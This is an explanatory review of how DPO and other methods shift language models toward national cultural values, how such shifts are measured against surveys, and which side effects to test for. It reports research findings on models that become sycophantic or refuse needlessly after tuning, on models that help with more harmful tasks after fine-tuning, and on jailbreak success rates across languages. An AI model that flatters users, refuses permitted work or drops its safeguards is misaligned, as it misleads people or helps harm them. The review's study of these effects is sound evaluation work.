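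*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* applies this to one WVS question, "How important is God in your life?", with answers from 1 to 10. Three models answered it 100 times for each of 63 described people, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. (A test of default values would leave the description out.) The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which for $K$ ordered options is

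$$\hat{W} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \big|F_P(k) - F_M(k)\big|$$

Here $F_P(k)$ is the share of people who chose option $k$ or a lower one, and $F_M(k)$ is the same share for the model. The sum is the average number of steps answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Dividing by $K-1$ gives a number between 0 and 1.

Take the statement "Adult children should put an ill parent before their career". All the figures in this table are invented.

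| | Agree strongly (1) | Agree (2) | Disagree (3) | Disagree strongly (4) | Average | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 20% | 15% | 30% | 2.40 | 0 |
| Model A | 5% | 50% | 45% | 0% | 2.40 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 25% | 25% | 15% | 35% | 2.60 | 0.07 |

The cumulative shares are 0.35, 0.55 and 0.70 for the people and 0.05, 0.55 and 1.00 for model A. The absolute differences are 0.30, 0 and 0.30, and dividing their sum by 3 gives a distance of 0.20. Model A's average matches the people's exactly, but it almost never gives the firm answers that 65% of them give. Model B's distance is a third of model A's, even though its average is wrong.

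Google's Gemma3-12B behaved much like model A on the question about God. It answered 7 for nearly all 63 profiles, although 39% of the Americans had answered 10, and its mean distance from the American profiles was 0.29. Comparing averages would have made Gemma look well matched to both Americans and Slovaks, because Americans averaged 6.7 and Slovaks 6.4.

Some scores even favour such a model. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), a model's score depends on how close its most frequent answer is to each respondent's answer. On the invented question, a model that always answered "agree" would be an average of 1.10 steps from respondents' answers. A model that reproduced the population perfectly would be scored only on its most frequent answer, "agree strongly", and would be an average of 1.40 steps away. Of the ten models tested, the two with the highest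 scores, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, were also the ones that tended to pick the midpoint.

The human responses also add uncertainty to the comparison. For profiles with about ten respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the distance was around 0.30 wide, and its width fell below 0.05 only with more than 300 respondents. A shift toward "older rural women in Slovakia" would be very hard to establish from a few respondents.

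### What two axes lose

The Inglehart–Welzel map turns ten WVS questions into one point for each country. *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries* defines traditional values as an emphasis on religion, ties between parents and children, and deference to authority, and secular-rational values as less emphasis on these. Survival values put economic and physical security first, while self-expression values favour environmental protection, equality and a say in decisions.

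*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) put the ten questions to six models built for Indian users and six general ones, collected 100 answers to each question, and converted them into positions on the map in the same way as for countries. No model landed in India's quarter of the map. With English prompts, the United States was closer to India than any of the Indian models was.

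The map is easy to read, but it puts religion, parental ties and authority on one axis, so a model that gave more weight to parents and less to religion might not move at all. A shorter distance to a country can also be misleading. When the researchers asked the questions in Hindi, the Indian models came 18% closer to India because they moved toward the United States, which lay in roughly the same direction.

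A match on a few dimensions is also weak evidence of a match on the others. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, grouped 65 countries by all six of Hofstede's dimensions and then by only some of them. Groupings based on one or two dimensions agreed with the full grouping hardly better than chance. This was true of both the human data and models' answers, so it is a limit of the dimensions themselves.

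Testing a model on its training questions is a separate problem. In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models for eight countries on about 150,000 question-answer pairs made from the WVS, and the models came out near their countries on the map. But the pairs covered every WVS question, including the ten used to build the map. The paper's comparison with Hofstede's separate questionnaire is better evidence.

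### How the format changes the score

Reversing the order of the answer options can change a model's score by more than countries typically differ. Khan and colleagues put 180 opinion questions to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They listed the options in ascending or descending order and asked for either a number or the full text of an option. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between 15 countries was 0.114, and these format changes often had a larger effect.

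That benchmark is easier to exceed than it sounds. One step on a four-option scale is 0.33, so a model that moves one step in the same direction on a third of the questions shifts by 0.11 on average. But a researcher training a model toward another country's values would be looking for shifts of about this size.

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), the small model Phi-3-mini favoured options near the end of the list, so reversing the scale changed its average answers by about 0.20. The researchers reversed the order for half of the answers to reduce this bias. Using the same order before and after training would cancel a constant bias, but DPO could change the bias, which would look like a change in values.

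Requiring a model to give reasons can also change its answers. Khan and colleagues had models rate job applicants' cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. When the models had to explain themselves before rating the letters, their ratings changed significantly on three of Hofstede's six dimensions. This adds to the doubt about Sun and Wang's replication on prompt language, which also required reasons.

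The result can depend entirely on whether the options include a neutral one. An earlier study had found that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above others when it had to choose between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale without a midpoint, and it again showed preferences. When they added "No preference", it chose that option every time. Users who ask open questions don't force a choice, so the answer with a neutral option is probably the better guide to what they see.

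Refusals leave gaps where the comparison would be most interesting. Wightman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused or failed to give a valid answer 20.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for DeepSeek V4. To compare all ten models, they left out eight questions, mostly on controversial topics or particular institutions. The test on God excluded proposed questions about homosexuality and abortion, partly because models might refuse to answer them. If tests keep dropping such questions, models will look closer to most cultures than they are. Instructing a model to answer anyway produces answers that users would rarely get.

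The language of the test can also hide a model's values. Most of the models in *Fluent but Foreign* followed instructions so badly in Hindi that the researchers dropped the version with both question and instructions in Hindi. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) tests only in English, partly because a low score in another language may just reflect the model's weak command of that language. Testing in English makes the scores easier to interpret, but it doesn't measure the answers a Hindi speaker would read in Hindi.

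*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) sensibly proposes that changing a question without altering its meaning should not much change the model's answer or the probabilities of the options. If a tuned model meets this standard in just one format, it has only learned how to fill in questionnaires.

### A country-by-country test of DPO

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team as the earlier *Fluent but Foreign*, is the most thorough test of DPO against human data. It uses the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the WVS with its European counterpart. The researchers selected 100 respondents per country to match the population by sex, age and education. They used language models to turn each respondent's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fitted the respondent's values and one that opposed them. They then used DPO at $\beta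 = 0.1$ to train a separate version of Llama-3.1-8B for each of five countries, with about 18,000 pairs of replies per country.

The researchers tested the models against a different body of research, GLOBE, which describes societies on nine dimensions using answers from over 17,000 middle managers. Each version of Llama answered 900 open dilemmas, GPT-5 Mini rated the answers from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the average on each dimension with the country's score. Training reduced the mean error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India, from 1.304 to 0.943). Telling the untrained model the user's country reduced it by only 1.4% to 6.3%.

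These gains are real, but most of them may not be specific to the country. The five trained models were on average only 0.089 apart on the nine dimensions, while the five countries were 0.494 apart. The error is a distance, so two models' errors for India cannot differ by more than the distance between the models. If the Indian model was about the average distance from the others, a model trained on Japanese or Brazilian data would have had an error for India of at most about 1.03, and so achieved at least about three quarters of the improvement. Perhaps the training mainly taught all five models to take sides, since the replies were written under instructions to do so.

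A model's answers could also move closer to those of people in the target culture just by moving toward a worldwide average. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models portray different countries as similar, near the middle of almost every value dimension. It therefore measures a model's closeness to a country relative to this tendency toward the average.

The Indian version also ended up further from India (0.943) than the five countries were from each other. Part of that gap could come from managers answering a questionnaire and a judge rating text using the 1-to-7 scale differently.

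The judge, GPT-5 Mini, is also a weak point because it wrote some of the training replies. Its ratings agreed closely with those of two other models, but one of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, had also written replies, and models can share a bias. In a blind comparison, 104 people in India, Brazil and Japan chose the trained model's answer as more typical of their country 66% of the time. The figure was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result could have been chance. The raters saw only the dilemmas on which the automatic scores differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker on ordinary questions.

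### Can a language stand for its speakers?

The Phi-2 experiment treated models' Chinese answers as a sign of Chinese values, which requires an argument like this one:

1. A model's answers in a language reflect the text it learned from in that language.
2. Speakers of the language wrote that text, and it expresses their values.
3. Those speakers share a culture.
4. People within a culture agree closely enough for a model's usual answer to represent them.

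So a model's answers in a language represent the values of the culture.

Political opinions trained into multilingual models in English carried over to other languages, so a model's answer in Hindi may owe a lot to English training data. The developer's nationality doesn't reliably predict a model's answers either. In one study, Qwen3-4B, built by the Chinese company Alibaba, rated the importance of God at 7 or 8 for most of the Chinese profiles, while the Chinese respondents averaged 2.8. This was the worst match of any model with any country in the study.

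Much of the text doesn't come from native speakers. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal and colleagues report that the developers of three Hindi models machine-translated English instruction data and added little original Hindi. For Jais 2, a stronger model supplied the preferred answers. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) describes a "cultural data funnel", in which explicit cultural content declines sharply through the later stages of training. Even if pretraining on Arabic text gives a model Arab views, later training may hide them.

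To see which population a model follows, the Indian study used 94 questions on which Indians and Americans disagree, and computed

$$\text{tilt} = \frac{S(\text{model}, \text{India}) - S(\text{model}, \text{US})}{1 - S(\text{India}, \text{US})}$$

where $S$ is the similarity between two distributions, with 1 for identical ones. The tilt is +1 for a model that answers exactly as Indians do and −1 for one that answers as Americans do. None of the models tilted significantly toward India with English prompts. Sarvam-M, which did best of the Indian models on the map, scored −0.22, further toward the United States than the general model its developers had started from. On whether military rule is a good way to govern, 53% of Indian respondents said it was somewhat or very good, and 63% of Americans called it very bad. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%. Putting the questions in Hindi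 changed the Indian models' tilt by only about 0.06 on average.

These models had between 7 and 24 billion parameters, and larger ones trained on more native text might do better. But the result shows that a model can be fluent in a language without reflecting the opinions of its speakers.

Spanish and English are each spoken in more than one culture, and many countries have several languages. The WVS therefore reports results by country and translates its questionnaire into every language that is the first language of at least 15% of a country's population.

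The assumption that people within a country agree is the hardest to defend. Wightman and colleagues compared ten recent models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel, and scored how closely they matched on a scale from 0 to 1. The models matched Swedes best and Bulgarians worst, with a gap of 0.090. The widest gap between social groups was 0.051, between Protestants on one side and Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians on the other. The score was 0.039 higher for people who were comfortable with their household income than for those who found theirs very hard to live on.

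The differences between countries hardly shrank when the researchers reweighted each country's sample to the same mix of age, education, income and other traits. But country alone explained only 7% to 28% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model. Adding 15 social characteristics raised this to between 28% and 43%. On 21 questions about basic personal values, country explained much less for most of the models. Country seems to matter more for opinions on public issues, which depend on national politics and media.

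A model's Chinese answers may still be useful as training data because they may contain Chinese values. A researcher can check this by comparing the answers with a survey before building any preference pairs.

### Who may choose the target

Leaving a model as it is still means choosing a target. In Europe, the default models in the study by Wightman and colleagues already matched richer and better-educated respondents more closely than others. This supports the case for local values. Someone in Jaipur who asks whether to refuse an arranged marriage has to live among relatives and neighbours there, and advice that assumes Californian expectations could serve them badly. A representative survey is also a better basis for a target than a developer's guess about Indians' values.

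But people may not want a model to repeat the values they report in a survey. The people who compared answers for *PLURAL* also said which answer was closer to their own values. Agarwal and colleagues report only the judgements about the country, reasoning that such a small sample can't represent a population's own views. One Japanese rater said that Japan stresses harmony, but that they cared more about individual expression. A model fixed to the national average would stereotype that person by treating them as a typical Japanese user.

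In a divided population, the average may describe hardly anyone. Responses to the invented statement about ill parents average 2.40, between "agree" and "disagree", although 65% of people hold a firm view. A fixed target also preserves majority views that harm others. If a respondent thought that men have more right to jobs than women, the *PLURAL* method produced replies defending that view, and *PLURAL* leaves others to decide what to do with them. The trained models hardly moved on gender equality, perhaps because earlier safety training limited the change. Many people in the countries concerned would be glad of that. Few would want an assistant to recommend military rule in 53% of its answers because a survey found 53% support for it.

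An official line is even harder to justify as the standard. The rules in C-VARC follow the Chinese state's list of core values, which shows what the government wants people to value. A government's authority over laws doesn't extend to what its citizens privately think about family or religion. Where people fear punishment for an honest answer, survey answers may also move closer to the official line, leaving no independent standard to test against.

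Zhang and colleagues instead have regional models negotiate over principles, with each model balancing its own position against acceptability to the other side. The outcome is less one-sided than that of an ordinary debate between models, which tended to end near the American position. However, the researchers set the weights for keeping and conceding a position, and nobody in Iraq or Thailand agreed to the outcome.

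Users have to live with a model's advice, so they have the strongest claim to choose its values and should be able to change the defaults. A developer should at least publish the target for those defaults, the data behind it and the names of those who approved it. Agarwal and colleagues suggest in *Fluent but Foreign* that local universities and civil-society groups should look after the cultural data and be able to refuse its use. On questions that divide a population, presenting the main positions is easier to defend than picking one, even if that makes the model less distinctively Indian or Chinese.

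### A minimum test

A claim that DPO moved a model toward a culture's values should pass at least these five checks.

1. Use held-out questions. The test should cover topics that the preference pairs did not, and preferably come from another survey. Models have probably met the WVS questions and results in pretraining, so some of the questions should be new. The Polish model Bielik-11B shows that such a test can succeed. After supervised fine-tuning on Americans' answers to non-religious questions, its distance on the question about God fell by 16.8% for the five profiles it was trained on.
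2. Compare with human data from the target country and from others, using full distributions. Bielik's worst matches had all been Americans before training, and afterwards they were all older Chinese people.
3. Use several formats, with the options in both orders, with and without a neutral option, and in free text. The shift should be larger than the differences between formats. Refusals need their own count, before and after.
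4. Run the untuned model on exactly the same test. A second control, trained on pairs from a different country, shows how much of the gain any such training would bring.
5. Train a copy of the starting model in the reverse direction, with the chosen and rejected labels swapped. If both versions move closer to China, the cause is something that the two runs share, such as a new readiness to take sides.

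*PLURAL* tests on held-out questions and compares the tuned model with the untuned one. It has human data, but only as averages, and no reverse run. The study of political opinions has a reverse run and two formats but no population survey. The Phi-2 experiment has only the comparison with the untuned model.

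## Side effects and how to check for them

A tuned model could pass all five checks and still have become worse at mathematics or more willing to help with crimes. Most measurements of such side effects come from models that researchers tuned for something other than a culture's values, so they are better evidence of which side effects can occur than of how large they would be here.

### Knowledge, reasoning and fluency

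DPO's loss doesn't directly reward a model for keeping unrelated abilities, such as long division. Training can make even the chosen answers less probable, and the lost probability can go to text that nobody has checked. This kind of damage may explain Phi-2's odd English after 3,000 steps and CALM2's lower score on the ETHICS test.

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test, using DPO to train eight open models toward each of 15 values, such as honesty, creativity and justice. They also included deception and violence, to study the effect on safety. They took pairs of answers from four existing datasets, kept those in which exactly one answer expressed the value, and marked that answer as chosen.

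The table shows average changes over all 15 values at $\beta = 0.1$. GSM8K tests school mathematics, MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods.

| Starting model | Answers expressing the target value | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | 1.4% → 8.8% | −0.01 | −0.01 | −5.63 |
| OLMo 2, base | 1.9% → 5.4% | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.62 |
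| Mistral, base | 1.6% → 10.5% | −0.03 | 0.00 | −1.41 |
| Llama 3.1, after SFT | 3.0% → 4.1% | −0.02 | 0.00 | −1.05 |
| OLMo 2, after SFT | 2.8% → 4.1% | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.54 |
| Llama 3.1, finished assistant | 2.8% → 4.3% | +0.05 | 0.00 | +4.21 |
| OLMo 2, finished assistant | 2.7% → 3.9% | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.17 |
| Mistral, finished assistant | 2.8% → 4.5% | 0.00 | −0.01 | +3.11 |

Arora and colleagues conclude that a developer can train a value into a model without reducing its performance. Most of the changes are tiny, but the base Mistral's loss in mathematics would be three percentage points, because the GSM8K and MMLU columns seem to be fractions of 1.

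But the models' expressed values hardly changed either. In the five models that already had some assistant training, DPO alone raised the share of answers expressing the target value from about 3% to about 4%. The share rose more in the three base models, but all three scored slightly lower on GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

A lower $\beta$ changed the values much more. When the models were also instructed to express the target value, fairness appeared in 47% of answers at $\beta = 0.1$ and 82% at $\beta = 0.01$, and open-mindedness in 17% and 55%. The objective behind DPO implies this effect, but Bhatia and colleagues claimed the opposite about $\beta$. The benchmark scores are only for $\beta = 0.1$, so they don't show how the larger shift would affect performance.

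*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) also reports very small losses in models that learned new facts from preference pairs. The DPO stage changed the average score on six general tests by −0.008, with a measurement error of ±0.5. Half of the training data was general preference pairs, which helped, but the researchers did not isolate by how much. Mixing in such pairs would be an easy precaution in value tuning, as long as someone has checked which values they express.

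In *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025), DPO lowered scores on commonsense questions. Some of the trained model's answers gave the content of an option instead of choosing one, and others were replies like "Sorry, I don't know." The model may still have had the knowledge and only stopped answering in the required format. A user who gets "I don't know" is no better off in that case, but the remedy would be different from the one for lost knowledge.

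The measurement of side effects closest to cultural tuning comes from supervised fine-tuning. *Multimodal Cultural Safety* (2025) trained GPT-4o to respect cultural norms when answering questions about images. The model's cultural safety scores rose by 37 to 60 percentage points, but its score on MMMU, a general test of understanding text and images, fell by 5.55%.

None of these benchmarks would detect a model answering in the wrong language, as Phi-3.5 and Llama may have done after DPO on English political statements. Developers can check for this by running language-detection software on free-text answers in every language that users write in. To check fluency, native speakers can compare answers from before and after training without knowing which is which. Multiple-choice tests are a poor substitute because the scoring software often only compares the probabilities of the options, so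 a model that writes badly could still score well.

### Refusals and honesty

Whether a model refuses a request depends heavily on the first few words of its answer. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) examines models fine-tuned on harmless data to carry out tasks on the web or write code. After fine-tuning, the models were far more likely to open with words that begin a task, even when the task was harmful. On one coding test, Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 28% more of the harmful tasks and refused 17% fewer.

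That was ordinary fine-tuning, whereas with DPO the risk depends more on the rejected answers. If both answers about the ill father go straight to advice, training on the pair should have little effect on how often the model declines. The risk is greater if the rejected answers are often refusals or balanced replies.

Arora and colleagues tested their models on 500 harmful instructions. Training toward empathy, honesty, legality or privacy increased refusals, and training toward violence or deception reduced them. Training toward creativity reduced refusals more than training toward violence did, an effect that would be hard to predict from the value's name.

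The way they built the pairs may have contributed. In 49% of the creativity pairs, the creative answer was originally the rejected one, so they swapped the labels. Some of the source data concern harmful requests, and a creative answer may have been rejected because it was dangerous. But they also swapped the labels in 55% of the honesty pairs, and training for honesty made the models refuse more often, so the swapping can't be the whole explanation.

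Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, found a clearer side effect, though they used supervised fine-tuning rather than DPO. They trained Llama 2 7B toward 154 profiles of Schwartz's ten values, 140 of which came from real respondents to a European survey. When asked to complete the beginnings of toxic sentences, the original model produced toxic text with a probability of 17%, while the value-trained models averaged 31%. Training on ordinary instructions lowered the probability to 5–6%. The value data weren't obviously toxic, since only five of more than 8,000 texts scored above 50% for toxicity.

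The results behind the average differ widely between values. Models that gave more weight to hedonism produced more harmful answers about sex and physical harm. Those that gave more weight to power produced more hate speech but less deception. On direct requests for harmful help, the value-trained models scored slightly better than the original Llama 2 in the three categories that Choi and colleagues examined most closely. However, the original model seems to have had no safety training, so the experiment can't show how value training affects refusals that a model has already learned.

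Training toward a set of values can also make a model safer:

- In *When Personas Become Harmful* (2026), researchers trained models toward "global citizenship" values. DPO made Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 less harmful when they played a harmful character, but also less faithful to the character.
- *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise, and Safe* (2026) describes culturally aligned preference pairs covering 11 cultures. Training on them with ORPO, a relative of DPO, cut Mistral-7B's rate of culturally harmful answers from 71.96% to 3.07%.
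- *AdaCultureSafe* (2026) reports safer answers from Llama-3.1-8B in cultural scenarios after training on preference pairs about Chinese culture.

All three projects chose their preference pairs to reduce harm. A dataset about family duty is not built for that purpose, so the mixed results for Arora's 15 values are probably a better guide to its side effects.

Most finished assistants have already gone through preference tuning, so value tuning is a further round. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) studies DPO on one objective after another. The earlier preferences sometimes got partly worse, sometimes stayed the same and sometimes improved, and direct conflict between the objectives did not seem to be the main cause. A developer therefore can't rule out damage just by checking that the new preference pairs are consistent with the old ones.

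Safety also varies between languages. In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train Llama 3.1 on 100 safety pairs in each of seven languages, then tried to elicit harmful answers with two sets of requests. The table shows how often they succeeded.

| Language | MultiJail requests | AdvBench-X requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6% → 6.4% | 1.5% → 0.8% |
| Chinese | 20.3% → 3.2% | 12.5% → 1.2% |
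| Korean | 52.4% → 15.9% | 19.2% → 5.6% |
| Arabic | 16.8% → 2.5% | 6.2% → 0.4% |
| Bengali | 49.5% → 22.9% | 40.1% → 8.8% |
| Swahili | 37.8% → 37.1% | 48.6% → 18.2% |

An English test would have shown a fairly safe model both before and after training. A single set of requests isn't enough either, because in Swahili one set shows no improvement and the other shows a large one. The results were worse for Gemma 2, whose average on MultiJail hardly changed (10.95% to 10.64%) and which became slightly less safe in Bengali.

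There is less evidence on honesty. On TruthfulQA, two of the three finished assistants improved, especially after training toward honesty. But training toward any of the 15 values made the models express more empathy and validate the user more, which could lead them to tell people what they want to hear. Arora and colleagues cite earlier work in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and caused more errors, including on medical questions. Training on pairs that favour harmony or respect for elders might have a similar effect, but these experiments didn't test that.

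To check refusals, a developer should include harmful requests that appeal to the target value. After training a model toward parental authority, for instance, the developer could ask it how to force a daughter into a marriage "for the good of the family". To check honesty, the developer can state a false belief and ask for advice that depends on it. Asking the model whether it values honesty isn't enough because, according to *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), models can state a value and then give advice that doesn't follow it.

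### Loss of variety

Because DPO multiplies odds, it can make a model's answers more uniform than the preferences it learned from. If a model initially gives two answers equally often and 60% of judges prefer the communal one, the exact DPO solution at $\beta = 0.1$ gives that answer 98% of the time.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, measured a similar loss, but only after supervised fine-tuning. They say they did not test DPO partly because reliable preference labels for cultures are hard to make.

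They trained six models on answers from the World Values Survey, using 20 respondents from each of 14 countries. The trained models then played other respondents from those countries, with prompts such as "Imagine you are a Chinese female teacher". Alignment is the average similarity between a model's answers and those of the people it plays. Diversity is the average difference between its answers for people $p_i$ and $p_j$ from two different countries, $c_i$ and $c_j$:

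$$\mathcal{D} = \mathbb{E}_{q,\,p_i,\,p_j}\big[\,1 - S\big(M(q \mid p_i, c_i),\; M(q \mid p_j, c_j)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(q \mid p, c)$ is the model's answer to question $q$. For a question with $K$ ordered options, the similarity $S$ between two answers $y_i$ and $y_j$ is $1 - |y_i - y_j|/(K-1)$. On a four-point scale, two neighbouring answers therefore contribute 0.33 to diversity, and two answers at opposite ends contribute 1. For unordered options, $S$ is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. The table gives diversity multiplied by 100 and the average number of different options each model used per question.

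| Model | Diversity | Options used |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 2.48 → 1.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 2.06 → 1.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 2.31 → 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 2.66 → 1.06 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 2.39 → 1.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 2.64 → 1.19 |
| People | 37.9 | 3.61 |

After training, Gemma answered most questions the same way for nearly every persona, whether it was playing a Nigerian or a New Zealander. The alignment score alone would not have shown this, because it rose for every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points.

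The models often, but not always, settled on the most common human answer. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a cautious middle choice that stays close to most people's answers. But always answering "somewhat" would have scored higher on their own similarity measure (about 0.79 against 0.74), so some of the collapse remains unexplained.

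They also looked for a cause inside the models and found that, in most settings, fewer than 10% of the neurons most active on the survey questions before training were still among the most active afterwards. They suggest that fine-tuning concentrates cultural information in a small part of the network, but they don't present this as proof of a cause.

The result matters for value tuning because a model trained toward Chinese values should still be able to report what Americans think. DPO may have a similar effect, since the five country versions of Llama that Agarwal and colleagues trained with it were much closer to one another than the five countries are. Running the same role-play test before and after DPO would show whether this happens in a given model. The test should sample many answers, because a model that always gives its most probable answer will look uniform even if its probabilities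 match the population's.

### Stereotyping

A model can match a group on average while misjudging most of its members. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem by prompting models, not training them, so its results apply to DPO only by analogy.

They took 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey and had seven models answer 55 questions for each of them. The models received either no information about the person, a short profile (age, education, occupation and so on), or a conversation with someone fitting the profile about careers or investments. Accuracy is the correlation between the model's answers and the person's own. The homogenisation rate is the share of people for whom the model's answers are closer to the typical answers of their group than their own answers are:

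$$H = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{1}\big(\lVert m_u - c_g \rVert < \lVert h_u - c_g \rVert\big)$$

Here $U$ is the set of people, $m_u$ and $h_u$ are the model's and the person's answers, and $c_g$ holds the median answers of the person's group. If another random member of the group answered in the person's place, the rate would be about 50%.

| Model | Accuracy, no profile | Accuracy, profile | Homogenisation, profile | Homogenisation, conversation |
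|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% | 32.4% |

Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate, and all five had homogenisation rates above 50%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models gained accuracy by erasing individual differences.

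The high homogenisation rate comes mostly from relying on a profile that gives only a person's age, education and occupation. Even a perfect forecaster can hardly do better with that information than guess the group's typical answers, so its rate would also be very high. A lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model predicts the individual better. With conversations, GPT-5.1's rate fell to 32.4%, but its answers got no closer to the person's, and its accuracy fell from 0.613 to 0.539 with career conversations and 0.574 with investment ones.

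A model tuned toward a country's average would apply the same profile to every user, and users couldn't remove it. A suitable test is to ask the same question with and without personal details that go against the average, such as "My father is ill, but he left us when I was six and I barely know him." A model that has learned something about family duty should change its advice or at least address the estrangement, while one that has learned only a national stereotype will still say that the user should stay by his side.

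### Values that nobody meant to change

Steering one value tends to shift others, and *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) treats values as causally linked. Arora and colleagues found, unsurprisingly, that training toward creativity also brought more innovation and that training toward justice brought more fairness. Other effects would be harder to predict. For example, the models trained toward humour sometimes claimed to have a physical body.

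More worryingly, preference data may carry the opinions of the people who rated them, even when the conversations have nothing to do with those opinions. Two researchers tested this with DPO on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. They used neutral everyday conversations rated by people in the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico, and trained one model per country on about 600 preference pairs each. They then compared the models' answers to international opinion surveys with those of people in the four countries.

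They found no reliable transfer. The American and British models matched their own countries slightly better than the other three countries (by 0.022 and 0.021 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1), while the Mexican and Chilean models matched theirs slightly worse (by 0.016 and 0.033). Roughly this pattern would be expected if the choice of raters had made no difference, because all four models were closer to American and British opinion, at about 0.74, than to Chilean and Mexican opinion, at 0.70 to 0.72. Any of them would therefore seem to have an advantage in matching Americans. Comparing two models on the same country is more informative, and the British model matched Chileans better than the Chilean model did, by 0.0024.

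The researchers also looked for differences in style between the American and British models. Three of 22 features differed reliably. The American model's texts had more colons and a more varied vocabulary, and the British model's had more question marks. A classifier that used all 22 features correctly identified which model wrote a text 52.67% of the time. Since 150 of the 290 texts came from the American model, always guessing "American" would have been right 51.7% of the time.

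The design is too weak to rule out transfer in general. The model was tiny, the datasets were small, and the researchers compared the trained models with one another instead of with the untrained one. The result is therefore little evidence that tuning a large model on tens of thousands of pairs would leave other topics unaffected. Developers can check for transfer by testing the model on topics that the pairs don't mention, such as immigration after training on family duty.

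### A before-and-after test list

A single average over all the tests would be easy to report. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the loss of general ability in this way, as the drop in the average score over $K$ benchmarks:

$$F(\pi_\theta) = C(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - C(\pi_\theta), \qquad C(\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k(\pi)$$

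where $c_k(\pi)$ is the model's score on benchmark $k$, from 0 to 1. But a model that loses 0.10 in mathematics and gains 0.02 on each of five other tests has $F = 0$. It is safer to report each result separately, for the model before and after tuning, with the same prompts and sampling settings.

| Side effect | Test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lost knowledge or reasoning | Several benchmarks, some with free answers | Skills that no benchmark covers |
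| Worse writing | Native speakers compare answers without knowing which model wrote them | Habits that show up only over thousands of answers |
| Wrong language | Language detection on free answers in every language | Translated phrasing in the right language |
| Weaker refusals | Harmful requests in every language, some of which appeal to the target value | Attacks spread over a long conversation |
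| Needless refusals | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Vague answers that avoid the question without refusing |
| Flattery and dishonesty | Requests for advice based on a false belief | Flattery where there is no fact to check |
| Loss of variety | Many sampled answers, and role-play of people from several countries | Variety that is only noise and doesn't match people's |
| Stereotyping | The same dilemma with details that go against the national average | Assumptions that a name or a dialect sets off |
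| Unplanned value changes | A broad values survey and open requests for advice on topics outside the training pairs | Values that neither the survey nor the requests touch |

Comparing the steered model with the copy trained on swapped labels, from the earlier checks, can help identify the cause of a side effect. If both get worse at mathematics, the likely cause is the training itself, and a higher $\beta$ or some general preference pairs may help. If only one refuses less often, the cause is more likely to be its new values or the style of the chosen answers it was trained on.

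Developers should also run the less demanding tests at several points during training. An earlier checkpoint of Phi-2, for example, might have expressed the new values without the odd English.

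## How prompting, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and activation steering compare

If DPO's side effects are too severe, a developer can change a model's expressed values in other ways. With prompting, the developer names the culture in an instruction. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers, while reinforcement learning trains it by rewarding answers it writes itself. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs.

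| Method | What the developer needs | How long the change lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
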